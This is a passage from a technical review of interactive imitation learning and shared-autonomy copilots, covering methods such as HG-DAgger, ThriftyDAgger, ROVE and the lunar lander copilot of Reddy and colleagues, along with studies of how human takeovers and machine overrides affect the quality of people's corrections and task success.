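Kelly and colleagues warn that they had too little test data to draw firm statistical conclusions, and present the result as a reason for further trials. Judging from their collision rates, the other two policies each drove about a kilometre. A policy that averaged one collision per kilometre would still drive a kilometre without a collision about 37% of the time.

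They suggest that DAgger became unstable late in training because the driver's perceived lag grew as β fell, which made the labels worse. They did not measure label quality. The falling β also changed the data in another way, because a learner that drives more gets into stranger situations, and its policy may be unable to fit them all. Laskey and colleagues saw this happen with a simulated supervisor whose labels were reliable. HG-DAgger's success doesn't settle the question, since it differs from DAgger both in how much authority the driver has and in which situations receive labels. The learning curves also show progress per label rather than per hour, which favours HG-DAgger because its driver spends much of the time watching without producing labels.

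The moment a driver takes over can show the system where it is unreliable, even if the driver then corrects clumsily. The learner in this study was a group of neural networks, and the program measured its uncertainty by how much their answers differed. It recorded the uncertainty at every takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. Kelly and colleagues then started the finished policy in comparable situations above and below the threshold. Above it, the car had 12 times as many collisions per metre and 20 times as many road departures.

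### What takeovers cost

The driver has to watch the car constantly. Kelly and colleagues accept that their method is unsuitable where a person can't spot danger and react quickly. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the method also assumes a consistent expert. The paper is about designing a driving function for ordinary motorists, and it rejects this kind of learning because average drivers can't be expected to take over consistently.

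Even attentive people tend to take over late. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for 24 training runs in all. A separately trained program estimated how likely the robot was to succeed from each situation and after each action. Takeovers followed a period in which this estimate had stopped rising or had begun to fall. The robot's actions at the moment of a takeover scored almost the same as its other actions, which suggests that people weren't reacting to single bad actions. HG-DAgger's formula doesn't capture this, because *g* depends only on the current situation, whereas these supervisors were reacting to the recent past.

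The corrections were also worse than expected. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared each one with the best action their reference program had for the same situation. People's corrections fell further short of that action than ordinary human demonstrations did, and they did not reliably improve the robot's chances of success. This counts against the assumption that a person in full control will supply good labels. But it does not show that taking over makes people worse at the task, since corrections begin when the robot is already stuck, and those situations may be harder. The shortfall may also partly reflect a difference in approach. The finished policies favored different actions from the people, although both succeeded about 70 to 80% of the time. The researchers think the actions differ because a supervisor can't see the robot's whole plan and may, for instance, grasp an object from the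 right when the robot has been learning to grasp it from the left.

Handovers can spoil the data too. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a person takes over a robot arm that is pressing on something, the arm jerks because the person does not instantly reproduce the force it was applying. People using a joystick also need a moment to get used to the controls. The computer records the resulting unintended movements as labels.

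A long takeover has the opposite problem: once the person has recovered, they carry on competently, and the robot moves away from the situations the learner would have reached. Wang and Kantor argue that human-gated methods get better data from experts but have this drawback. The longer the expert keeps control, the more the new data resemble ordinary demonstrations.

### Robots that ask for help

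If watching is the main burden, the robot can decide when it needs a person. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) let a robot request a takeover for either of two reasons. One is novelty, which the program measures, much like Kelly and colleagues' doubt, by how far several copies of the policy disagree. The other is risk:

risk(*s*, *a*) = 1 − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*Q* is the estimated probability of reaching the goal, discounted so that later success counts for less. Risk covers situations that are familiar but delicate, such as threading a ring over a peg. The supervisor sets a budget, say 1% of time steps, and the robot requests help when novelty or risk is in the top 1% of the values recorded so far. It takes control back when its action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below its median. This stricter condition makes each of the person's takeovers longer,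 so there are fewer of them.

In a simulated ring-and-peg task, the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. Better timing may not fully explain the difference, because ThriftyDAgger also had more human data. Its supervisor gave an average of 43.6 commands in successful training episodes, compared with 20.3 for HG-DAgger. On a real surgical robot that wound a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger used similar amounts of human data, 15.2 and 13.9 commands, and had similar results, with 12 and 10 successes in 15 trials.

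Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as

*B* = *C*(*L* + *I*)

where *C* is the number of takeovers per episode, *L* is the time lost in switching, and *I* is the number of commands in each takeover. In the ring task, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 takeovers per episode and HG-DAgger 1.49. Setting 0.88*L* + 43.6 equal to 1.49*L* + 20.3 gives *L* ≈ 38, so by this formula ThriftyDAgger was the lighter burden only if each switch cost more than about 38 time steps. The formula leaves out the effort of watching, however, which is what robot-requested takeovers are supposed to save.

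That effort mattered when ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. They completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 5.1 with HG-DAgger, and also had time for a card-matching game. They completed 3.0 with SafeDAgger, an older method that calls in the person when it predicts that the robot's action will differ from theirs. SafeDAgger interrupted them 22.1 times per session, compared with 7.9 for ThriftyDAgger, and they found it more frustrating. Letting the machine decide when to switch control can therefore bring back some of the constant switching that HG-DAgger was meant to end. The study counted completed tasks but did not grade people's corrections, so it doesn't show whether fewer interruptions also produce better labels.

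A strict budget can leave a robot without help it needs. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Physical AI* that reducing human assistance saves money but can make a robot less safe in this way. In a more recent system, described in *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026), a robot that fits parts together calls a person when the force it measures differs from the force it predicted, so one person can look after several robots.

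### Correcting a robot that keeps moving

Xu and colleagues removed the handover. Their robot keeps running its own policy while a person holds a handle on the end of the arm and pushes it where it should go. The controller makes the arm behave like a spring with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a steady push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, moves it about one centimetre off its planned path. The person presses a key to mark the start and end of each correction. The computer records the robot's original command, the human adjustment and the contact force.

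The main policy then stays unchanged, while a second, smaller network learns to predict the adjustments and adds them to the main policy's movements. The smaller network updates its commands 50 times a second, whereas the main policy plans once a second. It also predicts how much force the robot should apply, so it can learn, for example, to press a book firmly against a shelf.

The researchers compared gentle pushes with full takeovers on the same handle. For a takeover, they cleared the robot's pending commands and set the stiffness to zero, which left the person in sole control. They collected 50 correction episodes with each method and tested every resulting policy 20 times per task.

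| Success rate | Flipping up a book | Fitting a belt onto pulleys |
|---|---|---|
| Main policy alone | 40% | 20% |
| With corrections from takeovers | 55% | 40% |
| With corrections from gentle pushes | 100% | 70% |

Policies trained on takeovers sometimes made large, jerky movements, such as pulling the fingers away before the book was standing. With 20 trials each, the belt result is less certain than the book result.

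This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of control authority. The person pushing the handle has less control than the person who takes over, because the robot keeps pulling towards its own plan, yet the pushes gave better data. Unlike with the random coin, the person can feel which way the robot is pulling and how much of the movement is their own. The push also limits the size of the correction, which keeps the robot near situations it has learned from. People can apparently give good input while sharing control, at least if the division of control is steady and they can sense it.

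The method worked best when the robot's behaviour stayed fixed during data collection. In a variant, Xu and colleagues retrained the correcting network after the first 20 episodes, then after every ten more. The demonstrator had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final policy failed every time. The researchers attribute this to unstable training, though the demonstrator also had to adapt to a robot whose behaviour kept changing.

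### Repairing the data after a takeover

Wang and Kantor don't change how takeovers work, but correct for drift afterwards. The expert keeps uninterrupted control, as in HG-DAgger. The program then generates positions near the recorded path that the learner might have strayed into, and labels each with a smooth movement back to the path. The expert never feels any disturbances, whereas in DART they have to steer through them.

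The added positions should be about as far from the path as the learner's own errors would take it. To estimate that distance, the program runs the learner in simulation while pulling it towards the expert's path. Let *s*, between 0 and 1, be the learner's share of control, *W* the error at which it would settle alone, and *x* the error at which it settles under the pull. The two pulls balance when

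*s* *K*ₗ(*W* − *x*) = (1 − *s*) *K*ₑ*x*

where *K*ₗ and *K*ₑ are the strengths of the learner's and the expert's pull. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = *sW* / (*s* + (*K*ₑ/*K*ₗ)(1 − *s*))

At *s* = 1 the pull disappears and *x* equals *W*. The program measures *x* at 13 settings of the blend and fits this curve to find *W*. It does this instead of simply running the learner with no pull because the learner would then often take a different route, and its distance from the expert would mean little.

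On a simulated flat arm with three links, HG-DAgger reached 79.9% success after one round and 87.3% after five. Adding the invented positions raised these figures to 82.0% and 89.3%, and the average gain over all rounds was 2.8 percentage points. In a more realistic simulation, where an arm had to reach a lever in a cluttered engine room, training on demonstrations alone gave 58.0% success. After two rounds, HG-DAgger reached 58.1% and the new method 63.4%, with standard errors of 4 to 5 points. A path-planning program served as the expert in all these tests, so the results are relevant to the drift caused by long takeovers but don't show how well the method copes with late or clumsy human corrections.

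*ROVE* (2026) studies takeovers of a humanoid robot with many-jointed hands. When the robot is about to fail, a supervisor pauses it. An operator wearing a motion-capture suit and a virtual-reality headset then copies the robot's pose as closely as possible before taking control. Even skilled operators then hesitate, pull the hands back or spend time adjusting. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage. The recovery stage begins once the operator is making real progress.

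HG-DAgger treats both stages as equally good examples. On this robot, it did worse in both tasks tested than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and the robot often became hesitant. This is stronger evidence against HG-DAgger's central assumption than the test-car results were for it, because the operators had full control and their labels still made the policy worse.

*ROVE* instead trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate how well things are going at each moment. Each step subtracts one point and a failure subtracts 500. The program also subtracts 500 points at the end of the adaptation stage, so that the operator's later success doesn't raise the estimates for the near-failure and the fumbling. Because the data mix good and bad attempts, the critic gives more weight to outcomes better than its estimate than to worse ones, in a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3. The program then labels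 as good the 30% of movements that the critic estimates most improve the robot's prospects, and labels the rest as poor. The policy learns from both kinds to produce good movements.

Over three rounds of collecting data and retraining, success rose from 45% to 80% at wiping marks off a whiteboard (20 trials) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster (30 trials). Another test moved the 500-point penalty to the start of the takeover, so that the adaptation stage counted as part of the recovery, and extended the critic's lookahead from 16 steps to 50. Success on the whiteboard fell to 50%. With the longer lookahead but the penalty in its usual place, success was 65%. Moving the penalty therefore lowered success by 15 points, or three trials out of 20.

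Teegavarapu and colleagues use corrections more loosely still, as hints about what to try. Their program learns mainly from whether the task succeeds, and adds a small bonus to the reward for every action a person takes during a takeover. A simple bonus would backfire by teaching the robot that getting stuck leads to a rescue and then a reward. The program therefore keeps two sets of estimates, only one of which includes bonuses. That set counts the bonus for the current action but takes its forecast of later rewards from the other set, so the bonus doesn't spread back to the mistakes that led to the takeover. As the robot improves and people take over less often, the bonuses disappear.

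They compared this method with one that also combined imitation of corrections with trial and error but gave no bonus. A two-armed robot trained with the bonus put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 trials, compared with 0% without the bonus. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of ten trials, compared with 30% without the bonus. People also had to take over less during training with the bonus.

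## A copilot that picks the acceptable action nearest to the user's

Unlike a driver who takes over a learning car, the lander player never gets full control, because most people crash if the copilot leaves them alone for long. Reddy and colleagues wanted a copilot that would correct bad suggestions but stay close enough to what the player suggested that the player could still use the results to steer. At each step, their copilot discards the actions that are much worse than the best one, then takes the remaining action most similar to the player's suggestion.

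### What the copilot knows and what it has to learn

Earlier programs of this kind usually worked out the person's goal, then helped them reach it. Their designers had to supply a model of how the craft moves, a list of possible goals, and a model of how a person would act given each goal. Reddy and colleagues built a copilot that needs none of these. It receives eight readings from the game, followed by the pilot's current action. The readings are horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical speed, tilt, rate of rotation, and whether each leg is touching the ground. They don't include the flags.

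A small neural network turns this list into a value for each of the six possible actions. Because the key press is on the list, it can change the values. If rounds in which the pilot pressed right tended to end well when the craft moved right, the network learns to value rightward actions more highly whenever the pilot presses right. It learns this from the reward alone, which has two parts:

*R* = *R*ₖ + *R*ᵤ

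The program can compute the known part, *R*ₖ, from a formula at every step. In the lander game, this part penalises speed and tilt, which are dangerous wherever the pilot wants to land. The user's part, *R*ᵤ, depends on what the pilot wants. The designers have no formula for it, so the program must receive its value from outside, for instance when the pilot presses a button after a round to report success or failure. This split saves people a lot of time, because the copilot can learn to avoid crashes without a person and needs one only to learn what that person's key presses mean.

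The copilot has no memory of earlier presses, so it can't add up evidence as the system in the two-site example did. Reddy and colleagues point out that past presses also contain information about the goal, but in their tests a copilot that used only current information worked better. If a pilot presses the wrong key after ten correct ones, the ten affect the copilot's choice only through where they have already taken the craft. This makes the copilot unusually dependent on the quality of each press.

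Reddy and colleagues also tried two versions with more information. One used a model of the pilot to compute the most likely landing site. The other had a list of possible sites and a second network that predicted the right one from the pilot's recent commands. With a simulated pilot, both could beat the plain copilot, and the version with a model of the pilot did best. But these versions are more vulnerable if overriding changes how people press the keys. Reddy and colleagues trained the second network on flights by an unassisted pilot, so a pilot who flies differently with help would make its predictions less accurate, as in the two-site example. The plain copilot does its final training on flights that it assists, so it at least learns from the presses people make while sharing control.

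### Learning between rounds

The network learns by Q-learning, a standard method that moves the estimate for each action towards a target. If an action earned reward *r* and led to situation *s*′, the target is

*y* = *r* + γ*Q*ₒ(*s*′, *a*\*)

where *a*\* is the action that the current network rates highest in *s*′, and *Q*ₒ is an older copy of the network. Having one copy choose the action and another score it reduces the risk that a lucky overestimate will reinforce itself.

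Q-learning suits a copilot because it can estimate the value of the best action even when the craft takes a different one. The designers can therefore add a separate rule that favours the pilot's suggestion without disrupting the learning. Reddy and colleagues used a version called neural fitted Q-iteration, which adjusts the network only between rounds, to keep the game from stuttering. Adjustments after every step would have had to fit into the 20 milliseconds between steps. Waiting until the round ends also helps the pilot, because the copilot responds to the keys by the same rule throughout a round, although that rule may change before the next one.

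The target formula values an action as if the copilot would take the best action at every later step, but in shared control it will keep making concessions to the pilot. An action may look acceptable because a perfect recovery is still possible, and the pilot may then make another poor suggestion that is only just acceptable. Several small concessions in a row could lead to a crash that none of the individual values predicted.

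### The rule, step by step

The copilot first subtracts the lowest action value in the current situation from all the others:

*Q*′(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, ·)

It then keeps every action for which

*Q*′(*s*, *a*) ≥ (1 − α) *Q*′(*s*, *a*\*)

where *a*\* is now the best action in the current situation and α is the tolerance, a number from 0 to 1 that the designers or the pilot can set. From the actions it has kept, it chooses the one that agrees with the suggestion in the most respects. A lander action has two parts, steering (left, right or neither) and the main engine (on or off), so the agreement is 0, 1 or 2.

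In an invented example, the craft is falling fast and drifting to the right, and the pilot presses right without firing the engine.

| Action | Value | Adjusted value | Agreement with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and engine | −20 | 10 | 0 |
| Engine only | −21 | 9 | 0 |
| Right and engine | −25 | 5 | 1 |
| Left | −27 | 3 | 1 |
| Nothing | −28 | 2 | 1 |
| Right | −30 | 0 | 2 |

At α = 0.6, an action needs an adjusted value of at least 0.4 × 10 = 4. The first three actions qualify, and the copilot chooses "right and engine", which slows the fall while the pilot still sees the craft go right. At α = 0, only the best action qualifies, so the craft goes left even though the pilot presses right. At α = 1, the threshold is zero, so every action qualifies and the copilot does what the pilot chose, which may well cause a crash.

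The subtraction is necessary because values are often negative. Without it, the bar at α = 0.6 would be 0.4 × −20 = −8, and none of the six actions would reach it. The subtraction also lets the designers multiply every reward by ten, or add a constant to all the values, without changing what the copilot does.

The drawback of this convenience is that the copilot can override the pilot even when obeying would do almost no harm. Suppose the craft is high above the ground with plenty of time to recover, and the six values are −20, −20.1, −20.5, −20.7, −20.8 and −21. The adjusted values are then one tenth of those in the table, so the copilot makes exactly the same choices, including overriding the press for right at α = 0.6. The pilot loses part of the command needlessly, and if overriding does degrade input, such overrides contribute to it as much as the necessary ones.

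How often the copilot overrides the pilot therefore depends on the pilot's suggestions as well as the tolerance, α. A pilot who always suggests the best action is never overridden at any setting, and one who always suggests the worst is overridden every time unless α is 1. Designers who want to control the number of overrides directly need another method, such as the penalties and budgets that *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (2021) compares with this rule.

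The measure of agreement causes a subtler problem. At α = 0.9 the bar in the example falls to 1, so "left" and "nothing" also qualify. Both match the suggestion only in keeping the engine off, so they tie with "right and engine", which matches it only in steering. The formula doesn't break ties. If a program broke them at random, the craft would go left one time in three when the pilot pressed right, and a more tolerant copilot would seem less obedient to the pilot than it did at 0.6. Choosing the most valuable of the tied actions would prevent this here. Another remedy would be to count agreement in steering more heavily than agreement about the engine, since a pilot can see at once which way the craft went.

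### What simulated pilots can show

Before recruiting anyone, Reddy and colleagues tested the copilot with simulated pilots. The laggy pilot flies well but repeats its previous action with probability 0.85 at each step, so it holds an action for an average of at least 6.7 steps, or 0.13 seconds. The noisy pilot flies well but acts at random 30% of the time. The sensor pilot fires only the side thruster that points towards the flags.

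| Pilot | Success alone | Crashes alone | Success with copilot | Crashes with copilot | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.6% | 15.6% | 0 |
| Sensor | 0% | 100% | 6.0% | 65.0% | 0.2 |
| Laggy | 15% | 75% | 28.7% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| Noisy | 15% | 70% | 24.0% | 16.0% | 0.5 |

A program that could see the flags and had no handicap succeeded 72% of the time. The copilot alone rarely crashed but almost never found the flags, and about 82% of its rounds ended with neither a crash nor a success. When the copilot was paired with the laggy or noisy pilot, the two succeeded more often together than either did alone, so the copilot must have been getting information about the flags from the key presses.

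Training with one pilot didn't always prepare the copilot for another. In a further test of 100 rounds per pairing, the sensor pilot succeeded 46% of the time with a copilot trained on its own presses, 10% with one trained on the noisy pilot's, and 0% with one trained on the laggy pilot's. The laggy pilot did about equally well with a copilot trained on its own presses (31%) and one trained with no pilot (29%). That meant a copilot could do most of its training before a person sat down at the keyboard.

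These experiments can't show whether overriding degrades input, because the simulated pilots respond to where the craft is, not to whether it did what they asked. The noisy pilot still acts at random 30% of the time even after the copilot has overridden it a thousand times in a row. The simulations show what a copilot can gain from a pilot of constant quality, but they leave out any harm that overriding does by changing the pilot's behaviour.

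When Reddy and colleagues varied the tolerance, the laggy and noisy pilots did best at about 0.5, but the sensor pilot did best at 0. At that setting, the copilot took whatever action it rated highest and used the pilot's presses only to infer where the flags were. This makes sense for the sensor pilot, which never fires the main engine and would crash if obeyed. But the same copilot would override a person whenever they disagreed with it, which the rule is supposed to prevent. The tolerance would be unnecessary if people kept pointing reliably towards the flags despite being overridden.

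Some people do seem able to work with a machine that uses their commands only as clues to what they want. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024), 24 people used the arrow keys to move a spiked ball and pop drifting bubbles. The ball was hard to control because it could cross the window in under a second. In one condition, the keys controlled it directly. In another, its movement was the average of the player's command and a program's. In the third, the program used the keys only to guess which bubble the player wanted and steered the ball by itself, much like a lander copilot at α = 0. Players popped more bubbles with each increase in assistance.

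That result is encouraging, but the program lost little if it guessed wrong and popped a different bubble, because every bubble was worth ten points. A lander that comes down in the wrong place, by contrast, has failed. The study is stronger evidence against what Aronson and Short call "stationarity", the usual assumption that people's input stays the same when help arrives. People pressed the keys for less of the time when the program did all the steering, and they described different strategies in different conditions. With direct control they worked out specific tricks such as lining up several bubbles, while with shared steering many just headed for a cluster.

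Simulated pilots can also differ from people in more basic ways. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, recorded 100 lander rounds from nine novices, then trained networks to imitate them. These imitation pilots crashed in 99.6% of rounds when flying alone. They still crashed in 98.8% of rounds with a copilot trained with a laggy pilot, and in 48.1% with one trained with a noisy pilot. A copilot trained with the imitation pilots cut crashes to 1.5%, but the pair landed between the flags in only 0.3% of rounds.

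This last copilot had very little success with imitations of people, but when 16 people flew with it, they succeeded an average of 90% of the time. The imitations may just have been bad, since small copying errors can build up, as they did with the forest drone. But the imitations also learned from unassisted flights and couldn't adjust to the copilot, whereas the 16 participants practised with it before the test. Schaff and Walter warn that people adapt to an assistant, which makes them hard to model well. Reddy and colleagues list this adaptation as an open question for their own method. If adaptation partly explains the 90%, then people changed their input for the better, at least with this copilot.

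### Twelve people and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues then recruited 12 people, 11 of them men, with an average age of 24. Each played 20 practice rounds, then 30 rounds alone and 30 with the copilot. The order of these two conditions varied so that practice wouldn't favour either one. The standard game was too hard for the participants, so the researchers strengthened the craft's legs. The copilot had first trained alone, and it continued training on each participant's data.

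The researchers set the tolerance to 0.6, which they judged about right for the game's difficulty and the average player's skill. When the player pressed nothing, the tolerance dropped to 0 and the copilot took full control. Players therefore needed an extra key to suggest doing nothing, for example to let the craft drift. Without that key, the copilot couldn't have distinguished a player who wanted to do nothing from one who wanted it to take over.

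Every participant succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot than alone. Schaff and Walter report assisted success rates between 30% and 80%. Each participant and the copilot together also succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but crashed more often too. Some extra crashes are expected, since a copilot flying alone can avoid the ground without ever trying to land in a particular place. Others may come from the concessions described above, which the action values don't take into account. The participants found the copilot good at preventing crashes, but somewhat inconsistent, and thought it steadied the craft too much, which slowed the descent.

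Because the study compared a copilot with no copilot, its results combine the benefits of steadier flight with any harm to the pilot's input. If worse key presses lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and steadier flight raised it by 50, the measured gain would be 30 points. Reddy and colleagues also found that pilot and copilot together switched between actions faster than a person alone, but that describes the craft's actions rather than the person's key presses. A direct test would have the same people fly at several tolerances, without knowing which, and count how often their side-thruster presses from comparable positions pointed towards the flags.

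*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest thing to such a test so far. It compared a copilot that altered the pilot's commands all the time with one that did so selectively. Both used the same diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise that has been added to an expert's actions. In flight, the model adds some noise to the pilot's command and then removes noise from the result, which pulls the command towards what an expert might do.

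The always-on copilot carried out the cleaned-up command at every step. The selective one carried out the pilot's own command unless the cleaned-up version was better for all nine places the pilot might want to land. Steering left is a good move for some of those sites, so the selective copilot allows it even when the flags are on the right. Tipping the craft over is bad for all nine, so the copilot overrides it. The selective copilot therefore always carries out the choices that reveal the pilot's goal, which the rule from 2018 doesn't guarantee. But McMahan and colleagues needed an expert program that could see the flags to compute the values, while Reddy and colleagues' copilot learned without one.

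Eight people flew 90 rounds in each condition without being told which one they were in.

| | Alone | Always-on copilot | Selective copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed between the flags | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| Crashed | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |

The participants also believed that their inputs affected the craft about as much with the selective copilot as when they flew alone, and less with the always-on copilot. This would make sense if constant alteration broke the link between a command and its result, and the pilots' commands then got worse.

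But the always-on copilot could have produced the same failures even with good commands, by pulling the craft away from the flags or keeping it in the air too long. Simulated pilots help separate the two explanations because their input can't degrade. With an expert pilot, success was 93.3% with the always-on copilot and 100% with the selective one. With a noisy pilot it was 75% and 83%, and with a laggy one 92% and 100%. Constant alteration therefore lowered success by about 7 or 8 percentage points even though the pilots never changed, compared with 23.5 points for the eight people. Degraded input could explain the remaining 16 or so points, but people also fly differently from all three simulated pilots, and the copilot may have misread them more often. McMahan and colleagues report outcomes and ratings, and nobody has yet compared the joystick movements.

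They also prove that a nearly perfect pilot does no worse with the selective copilot than alone, and that a very bad pilot does no worse with it than with the always-on copilot. The proof treats the pilot's policy as fixed, so it doesn't cover people who fly differently because the copilot is there.

People don't always feel less in control when a machine alters their commands. In Schaff and Walter's study, the 16 lander players rated the copilot as more responsive, and even more consistent, than a placebo that carried out every command exactly. Schaff and Walter suggest that novices may not have known how the craft was supposed to behave. To a beginner, a lander that tumbles after one wrong press may seem unresponsive even though it carries out every command. The copilot learned to make the smallest corrections that would keep the craft safe. When it flew a simulated drone, where it often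 overrode people to steady the craft, participants ran out of time more often, much like those using McMahan and colleagues' always-on copilot.

### Pilots who stop steering

Reddy and colleagues also tested their method on a real drone. The pilot had 30 seconds to land it on a small pad with its camera facing one of four objects: a red chair, a grey chair, some white foam boards or a door. The pilot saw only the picture from the drone's camera, which made the object easy to find but the pad hard to find. The copilot received the drone's position relative to the pad from a motion-capture system, but didn't know which object the pilot had to film. The pilot could choose among 18 actions, each combining one of six movements with turning clockwise, anticlockwise or not at all.

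Four people took part, with 20 attempts in each condition. They rarely reached the pad alone but reached it consistently with the copilot. Their success rate rose significantly, and their crash rate fell significantly. A crash meant landing off the pad or leaving the flight area. As in the lander game, people using the copilot succeeded more often than the copilot alone but also crashed more often. Reddy and colleagues call the evidence mainly anecdotal because so few people took part.

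The tolerance was 1 whenever the pilot pressed a key and 0 otherwise. At 1 the copilot follows every suggestion, so it never overrode anyone in this study, and the nearest-acceptable-action rule had no effect. The four people tested a way of handing over control, in which they flew while pressing a key and the copilot flew when they let go.

When the drone pilots flew alone, they pressed keys at a steady rate throughout an attempt. With the copilot, they turned the drone until the camera pointed at the right object, then mostly stopped pressing and left the landing to the copilot. Someone who looked only at the number of key presses might conclude that assistance had degraded their input, as with the lander player who gives up and watches.

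A better explanation is that the pilots were dividing the work with the copilot. Overriding can't have discouraged them, because the copilot never overrode them and helped only when they let go of the keys. They also stopped at a sensible point, after supplying the camera direction, which was the one thing the copilot couldn't determine on its own. Further key presses would mostly have supplied information about the pad, whose position the copilot already had more accurately than they did. If a pilot reliably lets go once the camera is pointing the right way, the lack of input also indicates that the current direction is the one they want.

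*Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example of people handing over control on purpose. Eleven experts and two students steered a robot-driven guidewire through a plastic model of a patient's arteries. In one of the six modes, an AI program steered only while the clinician held down a button. The program, trained entirely in simulation, succeeded 81% of the time there but only 23% of the time in the physical model when left alone. Several of the modes in which clinicians shared the work with it reached 92 to 97%, about the same as the 95% they achieved when they controlled the robot directly. People who had merely stopped paying attention could hardly have made up for a program that failed so often. Handing over at the clinician's discretion was also one of the two AI modes that best combined performance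 with acceptance. None of the AI modes beat steering the wire by hand, which succeeded every time.

Researchers often count a drop in user input as a benefit. *SAPS* (2026), which tested a method of sharing control with a pretrained robot program, reports that operators had to act for less than half of the task time and presents this as a benefit. It probably was, but the same figure could come from people who had lost interest or no longer felt responsible. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people guided a robot arm to grasp objects, and the more the robot helped, the less they felt that they were the ones acting. A weaker sense of agency doesn't mean that they gave worse commands, but it is a reason to check whether people who give little input are still paying attention.

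Changing the goal after the pilot lets go of the keys could show whether the pilot was dividing the work or had given up. Suppose the pilot is asked halfway through the flight to face the door instead of the red chair. A pilot who was dividing the work should use the keys again to turn the camera, while one who had given up would let the drone land facing the chair. The four drone pilots never faced such a change. Even if they let go because they were dividing the work sensibly, the recordings would show a system that learns by copying people how to aim the camera but almost nothing about how a person lands.

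## Copilots that are charged for each override

The tolerance rule sets no limit on how often a copilot overrides the pilot, and it allows overrides that gain almost nothing. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, by Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, describes copilots that either have a limited supply of overrides or lose reward for each one. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues wanted users to feel in control, and treated a low number of overrides as a reasonable sign of that. If Reddy and colleagues are right that overriding degrades input, fewer overrides should also keep the input more informative, though Tan and colleagues did not set out to test this.

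### Budgets and charges

The simplest method gives the copilot a budget of *b* overrides per round. The copilot receives the remaining budget as an extra input, along with the state of the game and the person's suggestion, so it can learn to save some overrides for the landing. When the budget runs out, the game carries out whatever the person suggests, and the copilot loses λ points of reward each time it tries to override. Each time step counts separately, so at 50 steps a second, a copilot that fires the main engine against the person's suggestions for one second uses 50 overrides.

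The second method has no limit but charges for every override. Let *h* be the person's suggestion and *a* the action the copilot carries out. The reward at each step becomes

*r* − λ*I*

where *I* is 1 if *a* differs from *h* and 0 if they are the same. Overriding then pays only if it raises the total expected reward by more than λ.

Charging for each override removes one fault of the tolerance rule, which treated two cases in the earlier lander example alike. The pilot's press was 10 points worse than the best action when the craft was falling fast, but only 1 point worse when it was high above the ground. If those values already account for future charges, a copilot with λ = 2 overrides the first press and follows the second. But the charge is the same however far the copilot's action is from the suggestion, so when it overrides, it takes the best action outright, and the craft goes left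 although the pilot pressed right. Under the tolerance rule at 0.6, the copilot would have fired the main engine and the craft would still have gone right.

Tan and colleagues use a small map to show the effect of λ. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and entering a pool of water loses 10. A simulated person follows a poor route across the map. At the highest charge, 3 points, the copilot overrides only steps that would take the person into the water. As the charge falls, it also steers the person towards the goal from more squares.

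A suitable λ is hard to choose because it depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer doubles every reward, the same charge has half the effect. In the third method, the designer sets a target instead, and the program finds the charge. The problem is to

maximise E[Σ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ *I*ₜ] ≤ *c*

where *c* is the number of overrides allowed per round, on average. Writing the limit as a share of time steps, *c*′, turns this into

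max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[Σ (*r*ₜ + λ(*c*′ − *I*ₜ))]

Training adjusts the copilot's policy π to raise this sum and the charge λ to lower it. If the copilot overrides too often, the term in λ is negative on average, and a higher charge lowers the sum. After each step, the program therefore updates the charge by

λ ← λ − η(*c*′ − *I*ₜ)

where η is a small step size. With *c*′ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, each override raises the charge by 0.009 and each step without one lowers it by 0.001, so the charge settles when the copilot overrides one step in ten. The sums leave out the usual discount factor. With it, later charges would count for less, and the copilot could override more as the round went on.

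### Results in the lander and Mario games

Tan and colleagues tested the methods only with simulated pilots. In the lander game, they used versions of the laggy, noisy and sensor pilots, plus a pilot that never pressed a key. On the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, they used a noisy player. For each setting, they trained ten copilots and tested each one over 100 rounds.

The fixed charge did best, reaching a given score with fewer overrides than the tolerance rule in almost every case. In Mario, it came close to the best possible score while overriding 21% of the time. But Mario is an easy case for a copilot. The copilot can see the screen, and every player is supposed to reach the flag at the end of the level, so it doesn't need the player's input to find out what the player wants. The 21% measures how much correction a noisy player needs. Whether a copilot that depends on the player's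 input could manage with so few overrides remains an open question.

The budget method did very badly with the laggy pilot, whose rounds last much longer than the others'. A budget of 100 overrides covers a quarter of a 400-step round but only a tenth of a 1,000-step one, and once it runs out, the copilot can no longer override the pilot. With the other three lander pilots, the method did about as well as the tolerance rule.

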